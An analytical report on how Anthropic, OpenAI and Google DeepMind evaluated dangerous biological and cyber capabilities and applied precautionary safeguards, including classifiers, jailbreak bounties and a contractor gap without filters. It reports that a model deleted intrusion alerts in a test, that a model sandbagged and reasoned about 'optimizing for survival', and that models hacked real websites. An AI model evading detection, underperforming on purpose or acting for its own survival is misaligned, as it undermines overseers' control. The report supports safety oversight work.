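The test closest to the feared outcome was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

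| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, improvement over internet only | Risk acceptable up to 2.8× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
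| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's 2.53-fold improvement in the planning trial was under Anthropic's line of 2.8. A company that wanted to use its ordinary safeguards could have cited this result, but Anthropic treated it as too close to the line. That seems right given the size of the trial. The stated margin on the internet group's score was 13 percentage points either way. If the group's true average was 20 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would be a 3.2-fold improvement, well over the line.

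The trial could fail to clear a model, but it could hardly have shown that one was dangerous. Anthropic had also set an upper threshold, a fivefold improvement, at which a model would create significant additional risk. Because the internet group scored 25 percent, a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125 percent.

In the long virology tasks, the model had five attempts to work through the steps of acquiring a pathogen on its own, including designing the workflow and writing laboratory protocols. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold at which Anthropic would rule the capability in. On the second, it scored between that threshold and the one for ruling the capability out. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models, and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Some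 outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

Other results were reassuring. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and Deloitte's staff saw mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. The virology questions with images gave no evidence either way, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts.

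The participants in these tests did no laboratory work. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how large a barrier the lack of such skill is. Anthropic had funded longer studies of the question. In the meantime, it could not make the affirmative case that its policy required, and it is hard to see how it could have done so on this evidence.

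### Ruling out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4

The case for leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was weaker than Anthropic suggested. The model scored above 50 percent on both long virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's own criteria called for more evaluation. Anthropic said correctly that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but ruling the model out required scores below the lower, rule-out threshold, and its scores were above it. The ASL-3 report went further and claimed that the model's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

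Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold in the planning trial, and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision, and it was probably right that the model was below the threshold. Still, Anthropic had working safeguards by then, and the only drawbacks of applying them to Sonnet 4 too would have been extra computing and some mistaken refusals. The same caution that led Anthropic to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 might have justified doing so.

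### Ruling out ASL-4 for Opus 4

When Anthropic releases a model under ASL-3, it must also show that the model does not need ASL-4. The weapons threshold for ASL-4 is substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources, for example by designing a new weapon. Anthropic called its work on these dangers "still preliminary", but believed its models were a long way from the threshold.

Anthropic had three main pieces of evidence about biology. The first was a set of questions about unusual engineering of harmless organisms, on which Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41 percent. Anthropic gave this little weight. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10 percent, and nobody knew what score would be worrying. Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the one before can hide when a series of small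 steps crosses a threshold.

All the models scored clearly below the lower line on four of six computational tasks related to pathogens. On one of the other two, half of the new models' answers scored above it. Anthropic discovered that models could get some very high scores by finding or remembering published results, which made those scores hard to interpret. Finally, a specialist spent two days trying to get help designing new weapons. Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place, but the specialist found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

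A separate ASL-4 threshold was the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. All the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do this.

The biology argument relies heavily on Opus 4's resemblance to Sonnet 3.7, so it is only as strong as the earlier finding that Sonnet 3.7 was far below ASL-4. This was probably enough for a 2025 model, but it would not work for a model that was clearly better than its predecessor.

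### What the higher standard added

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic theft. The deployment part of ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the security part requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

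The main new safeguard on users' conversations was a set of classifiers. To make them, staff divided uses of the model into those it should never help with, those that might be acceptable but were close to dangerous ones, and those that were clearly fine. They generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers ran during conversations and at first covered only biological weapons.

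Anthropic aimed the classifiers at "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working over repeated conversations. The safeguards were not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic expected people to find ways around the safeguards. Before the launch, it ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to report flaws in the classifiers, which were guarding Sonnet 3.7 for the test. This and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found fixes for them. It continued the bounty on Opus 4, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and set up slower monitoring that could catch what the live classifiers missed. It planned to fix new jailbreaks within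 days or weeks. Organisations with legitimate reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions could apply for exemptions, but Anthropic would vet them and keep monitoring their use.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and their computers would run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how much data could leave the systems where the weights were stored. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a thief on a slow connection would need a long time to copy them, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. Anthropic described these bandwidth limits as preliminary. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated.

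The system card includes one measurement of the classifiers' effect. On tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 percent of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76 percent with them. The change was small partly because most of the requests had nothing to do with biology. When Anthropic reran the biology requests, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. But these were simple requests, and a determined attacker would use a jailbreak.

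Anthropic was vaguer about the downsides. Its ASL-3 report describes the extra computing as "moderate" and expects wrongly blocked requests to affect only "a narrow range of traffic". Anthropic had reduced these mistakes significantly since the research stage, but the report doesn't give a rate. Extra computing and wrongly blocked requests are two of the main downsides in the break-even calculation, so an outsider can't use the report to work out how small a probability of danger would have justified the safeguards.

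### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it no longer covered an unusually skilled employee acting alone or an ordinary employee working for a foreign government.

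Anthropic called this a minor revision. The policy already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, on the grounds that a model at this level would not help them much. That reasoning applies less well to a skilled employee, who might pass the weights to someone the model would help a lot.

Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement instead of meeting it. The timing supports them, since Anthropic changed the standard at the last moment before a model became subject to it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to keep working on more sophisticated insider threats. Those threats were still out of scope in August 2026, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, Anthropic held that no frontier developer could meet the stricter requirement.

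That may be so, and a standard that nobody can meet is not much use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when an event is about to trigger it. He was discussing later changes to Anthropic's thresholds, but the same condition applies here.

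### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was supposed to include the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them. When Opus 4 came out, critics pointed out that the policy then in force contained no such tests.

A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The company later added, correctly, that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had introduced one of these, on state weapons programmes, in March 2025, less than two months before the release. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could rewrite its commitments whenever it liked, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up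 to hold the company to its mission.

So Anthropic kept part of the promise and formally withdrew the rest. It ran ASL-4 tests on Opus 4, which served most of the promise's purpose. But Anthropic had originally meant to settle the next level's warning signs before a model came near that level, and in May 2025 it was still working out which ASL-4 dangers to test for.

### Was it a precaution or a requirement?

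Anthropic could instead have told its critics that it had never formally reached ASL-3. It called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. If duties depend on a formal finding, a company might avoid them by not making one.

This worry is mostly misplaced for the duties in the 2025 policy. Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 for any model it released under ASL-3, and had to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Both duties applied whenever Anthropic used the standard, whatever its reason. The worry is more justified for the 2023 promise, which depended on "reaching" ASL-3.

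The word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic explained that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", and the abstract of its ASL-3 report states that the company had not determined whether the standard was required. Yet the system card lists ASL-3 as the safeguards "required" for Opus 4. The system card is right by Anthropic's own account of its rule, under which the company had to apply the higher standard unless it could determine that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could not. Anthropic had chosen to prepare the safeguards early, but once the test results were unclear, its policy did not let it release the model without them.

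### The step-down that did not come

Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and might return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it didn't.

Anthropic has given no public sign that it finished this work. Its log of policy changes and announcements includes neither a conclusion about Opus 4 nor a step-down in the entries up to May 2026. The contents of its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the updated model, Opus 4.1, list tests to rule out ASL-4 and "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. That suggests the company had turned its attention to the next level. It may have reached a conclusion about Opus 4 privately.

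Anthropic had little reason to continue testing whether Opus 4 was below the threshold. Proving that it was would have taken months of expensive work, and by the end customers would have been moving to newer models that were harder to prove safe by the same standard. The safeguards already existed, and the newer models needed them anyway. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections.

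A developer that provisionally applies a higher standard should therefore expect to keep it. This doesn't change the break-even probability when the safeguards are ready, because the benefits continue along with the drawbacks. But it matters to the biologists whose questions the classifiers block by mistake, because they may be waiting for a study that nobody plans to finish.

### Eleven months without classifiers

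In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one large group of people had been using its models without the classifiers since the launch. It reported this in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers, and uses their feedback in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got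 a job with one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious conversations. In 2025, Anthropic had described its classifiers as consistent across environments and had promised to vet and monitor anyone with an exemption. The contractors had an unintended exemption and were neither vetted nor monitored.

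After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

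The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This fits Anthropic's earlier view that a weapon would require long and repeated help. The review is reasonably good evidence, though it depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

The contractor platforms had a second problem. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

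These failures matter to the argument for precaution because the worked example assumed that the higher standard would prevent 80 percent of the expected harm. Even good classifiers can't achieve that if an attacker can find a route around them. The contractors' traffic may have been a small share of the total, but an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Anthropic decided carefully whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, as its policy required, but then failed for eleven months to notice that they were off for 50,000 people. Regularly sending known harmful requests through every route to the model would probably have revealed the gap much sooner.

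Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not cover the contractor platforms. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", which Anthropic has since corrected to "low". The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi describes one in a different area, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet during a test and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

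## OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings in biology and cybersecurity, 2025–2026

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI put its strongest safeguards so far on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, without having established that the model needed them. The concern, as with Claude Opus 4, was biological weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution against cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this, whereas Anthropic's policy had required it to apply the higher standard while it was in doubt.

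### What the framework says about doubtful cases

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The "High" threshold in biology, described earlier, concerns help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In cybersecurity, a "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

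Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's internal leaders. It can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outsiders. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

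A deep dive may also be inconclusive, and the framework doesn't state which safeguards apply if it is. The duty to have safeguards before release covers models that "reach" the "High" threshold, so on a literal reading this is a rule-in rule. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards before making a formal determination if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but it could still release the model before finishing that work.

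Other parts of the text are more cautious. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI will work around this or assume a conservative upper bound. It also requires extra safeguards for models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" the "Critical" level, though the text has no matching sentence for "High".

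Critics of the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework complained that it had no safety buffer and no promise to treat a nearly dangerous model as dangerous. The 2025 version partly addresses both complaints. Its indicative scores can serve as a buffer if OpenAI sets them low enough. The word "forecasted" amounts to something like the missing promise at the "Critical" level, but at the "High" level OpenAI only promises to prepare.

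### ChatGPT agent and biology

On 18 June 2025, a month before its first "High" rating, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. It did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It was planning laboratory studies with novices but would not wait for the results. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it rated below "High", and had used the experience to fix problems in its human review process. Like Anthropic, it had the safeguards ready before it had to decide.

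OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) are mixed:

- On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42 percent.
- On questions about obscure practical knowledge, it beat 80 percent of the PhD-level experts but not the experts' consensus answers.
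- On virology questions with images, it did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average.
- Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. It also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

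SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, found the agent about as good as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. On ten very hard questions of that kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Partway through the testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. Because of this weak elicitation, those scores probably understate what the agent could do.

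OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people with scientific backgrounds outside biology answer questions about making abrin, a toxin, or anthrax. Participants took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines alone and one with the agent available. On abrin, they averaged 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an improvement of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results weigh against an improvement that large, but they don't establish that the model was below the threshold.

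But the participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the study among its tests of the safeguards. A low score could mean either that the model couldn't help or that the safeguards stopped it, and the threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards. The quizzes also involved no laboratory work.

OpenAI concluded that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under a rule that requires stronger safeguards only once a model is shown to have reached the threshold, OpenAI could have released the agent with ordinary safeguards. It explained its caution by saying that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold. Each improvement since then had seemed minor, but several together could be enough to cross it. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on any single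 test. Anthropic had given a similar warning two months earlier.

#### The safeguards

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, usable instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked all of the agent's traffic for biological content and passed anything it found to a second, slower model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI could ban users who sought dangerous material and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

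A month earlier, an OpenAI representative had told Axios that the company needed "near perfection", with human reviewers to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In tests on deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84 percent of the material it should have blocked, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. It would do better on ordinary traffic, because some of the examples had already fooled an earlier version, but a determined attacker would look for these difficult cases. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many questions, and OpenAI patched all seven.

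The decision was well received. Fortune (2025) quoted one defender of the rating who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended the approach to other developers. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent*, published about a week after the release, was more critical. It said that OpenAI's security standard was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it, and that nobody could tell which capabilities would trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. The second complaint became a public dispute seven months later.

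### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

OpenAI had been expecting a "High" rating in cybersecurity too. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rated the model below the threshold but expected other models to cross it "in the near future". It also rated the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, below "High". GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as "High".

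OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or escape notice. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
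| Professional "capture the flag" | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Planning and running a whole attack |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% | Everything except web applications |
| Cyber Range | Attacking a simulated network from start to finish | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

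According to OpenAI, a model must do well on all three tests to be "High", but doing well on all three doesn't prove that it is. These tests have the same limits as the easy biology tests described earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the capability and applied the safeguards for that reason, although its framework has no rule requiring safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out.

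OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below "High" because it was not consistent enough, but the two models scored almost the same on CVE-Bench, which is the consistency test. OpenAI ran 34 of its challenges three times each, so the gap between 87 and 90 percent is about three attempts out of 102. If the earlier rating depended mainly on that test, GPT-5.2-Codex was very close to needing the safeguards too. The improvement on Cyber Range was much clearer, but that test is a poor measure of consistency because a model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts.

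#### What remained unproven

Nobody had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. Cyber Range had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. The model also failed two of the hardest scenarios, one of which required it to evade software that detects attacks. It appeared to pass that scenario at first, after it found a key in a log file and deleted the alerts it had set off, but it failed when OpenAI removed the key. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them.

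The evidence was stronger for the other part of the definition, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software, and it was still producing new results after tens of hours. But experts directed the work, so it doesn't show that the model could have done it alone. The evidence was also about finding bugs, and the definition requires a model to exploit them as well.

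OpenAI's public statements did not all match this evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its launch post that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Claims like Altman's should wait for the harder tests.

#### Who could use it

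People who defend computer systems need much of the same help as attackers, so OpenAI could not block the dangerous material outright. Logged-in users got the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. Those who often made risky requests had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep those capabilities. The model would refuse to help with clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. At launch, the model was available only inside OpenAI's Codex product and not through the interface that lets developers build on OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

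The monitoring missed many harmful messages and raised many false alarms. On difficult examples, it caught 78 percent of the risky or harmful requests and 89 percent of the risky or harmful answers. Only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were risky or harmful. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries, it worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests.

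OpenAI decided not to delay the release because of these jailbreaks. It argued that new ones would be hard to find, that it could fix them quickly, and that it would still monitor and ban the people who used them. This may be enough against an ordinary criminal, but the results make it hard to assume, as the worked example did, that the higher standard prevents 80 percent of the expected harm.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

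The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses a "High" cyber model on a large scale inside the company, a requirement it doesn't list for biology. A model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems that contain it or disable the software that monitors it, so OpenAI would need to show, for example, that it could detect and stop such an attempt.

OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the activity only afterwards, so it could not have prevented any harm. It admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use, but argued that no such report was necessary. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards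 only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed and listed the case under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group also argued that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group's interpretation of its framework was wrong, but again conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

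The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it explains why cyber capability is dangerous, so OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable, but the requirement itself is not conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also announced its reading in the same document in which it first gave a model the rating, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it.

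Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it treated doubt about autonomy very differently from doubt about hacking. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, but omitted the misalignment safeguards on the grounds that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It therefore required a positive finding before applying the misalignment safeguards, while admitting that it had no robust tests for autonomy, and it did too little testing to make such a finding likely. There were also some signs of the capability, as OpenAI itself thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

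Tests of the model's behaviour also raised some concerns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo warned that the model's improved ability to sabotage AI research might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI was making such an argument about autonomy.

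The question returned in July 2026 after an incident with "rogue" OpenAI models, when some experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted the company had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place. In September the Midas Project made a separate complaint, covering GPT-5.6 and Astra. It said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for "loss of control", that it had promised in a regulatory document in May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach (Capital, 2026, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*).

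### How the exception became the default

OpenAI soon made precautionary treatment routine in biology. In August 2025, it applied the same safeguards to its main GPT-5 reasoning model and explained the decision in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI then treated GPT-5-Codex as "High" because it had treated GPT-5 that way. By November, its explanation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a single sentence that began "Like other recent models". OpenAI began to do the same in cybersecurity after GPT-5.3-Codex, making GPT-5.4 Thinking its first general-purpose model with the "High" cyber safeguards.

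The biology rating was still provisional in February 2026, when OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as "High." The system card neither confirms that a model had crossed the threshold nor suggests removing the safeguards. It reports results from four sets of written questions but no laboratory study with novices, and written questions could not have shown whether a model had crossed the threshold. Every model still scored below the median expert on the protocol questions and above the median expert on the virology questions.

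In September 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a much later model than GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. This shows that OpenAI was right to expect rapid progress, but it can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached "High".

Carrying a rating over is sensible when each new model is at least as capable as the last and the safeguards already exist. But "High" now covers both models that OpenAI found had crossed the threshold and models that it could not rule out, and people soon lose track of which they mean. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI says its earlier biology models "reach this designation", although it had given ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 the rating without finding that they had crossed the threshold.

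OpenAI did not apply precautionary "High" ratings to every danger it tracks. It ruled out a "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement, where the model did about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on another. So the company still separates models it has cleared from models it cannot clear, as a rule-out rule requires. But the framework doesn't clearly require this approach, so OpenAI could go back to waiting for proof that a model has reached the threshold without changing its published rules.

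### If a rival releases a model without safeguards

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

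The reasoning is the same as in the worked example, where an unprotected rival raised the break-even probability from 10 to 20 percent. A developer that saw a 15 percent chance that its model was dangerous should have applied the safeguards before the rival's release, but they would no longer be worthwhile afterwards. OpenAI's clause is narrower than the escape clause in Karnofsky's primer. A developer could use Karnofsky's clause when a rival was merely close to building a more capable model, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has released one.

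The clause fits precautionary ratings poorly. To use it, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's model has a "High" or "Critical" capability, which it could not do even for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex, models it had built and could test freely. If OpenAI applied that standard strictly, a rival's model with uncertain capabilities could never justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model with uncertain capabilities. Accepting weaker evidence about the rival would mean treating uncertainty about OpenAI's own model as a reason to add safeguards and uncertainty about the rival's as grounds to remove them.

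The conditions also give less protection than they seem to. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would count as "more protective". OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, and once one dangerous model is freely available, it may decide that a second adds little risk. Several developers could each reason this way about the others.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The framework lists this as an ordinary part of the decision and doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge a change publicly, as the special clause does. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model, and outsiders might not find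 out.

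## Early-warning levels and safety margins: Google DeepMind, other developers and the EU code

OpenAI's framework is unclear about what should happen when a model's test results are inconclusive. Google DeepMind tries to deal with this problem by acting when a model reaches a level of ability below the dangerous one. When it introduced its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a threshold.

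### How an early-warning level works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Google sets the threshold, its Critical Capability Level (CCL).
2. It chooses a lower test result as the early-warning level, or "alert threshold". A model that gets this result might reach the real threshold before Google next tests for it.
3. When a model sets off the alert, Google's staff, with outside experts if necessary, assess how close it is to the threshold. They then write a response plan, which usually includes safeguards.
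4. Google decides whether the model has reached the threshold itself.

The right alert level depends on how fast models improve and how accurate the test is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, that scores rise by up to 4 points a month, and that the company tests every three months. A model just below the alert could gain 12 points before the next test. If the test can also understate a model's ability by 5 points, the alert should be no higher than 53. If scores rise twice as fast, the company must lower the alert to 41 or test twice as often. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for both adjustments but gives no figure for the buffer between the alert and the danger threshold.

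This is milder than Anthropic's policy, which required the full ASL-3 standard as soon as the company could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. An alert at Google only commits the company to investigate and make a plan. Google can set the alert quite low because a false alarm may lead only to some extra testing.

An alert also gives the developer time to build safeguards before it needs them. As in the worked example, a developer that has safeguards ready can justify using them at a much lower probability of danger than one that still has to build them.

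The main weakness is that Google has a lot of discretion over its response plan, and the wording on pauses has become looser. In the first version, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model set off an alert before suitable safeguards were ready. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the plan "may involve" a hold. The 2026 description of response plans doesn't mention a hold, although Google must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a threshold.

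The 2026 framework also lets Google respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger threshold. This is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google made the change for that reason or because the alert was inconvenient.

### The Gemini 2.5 alerts

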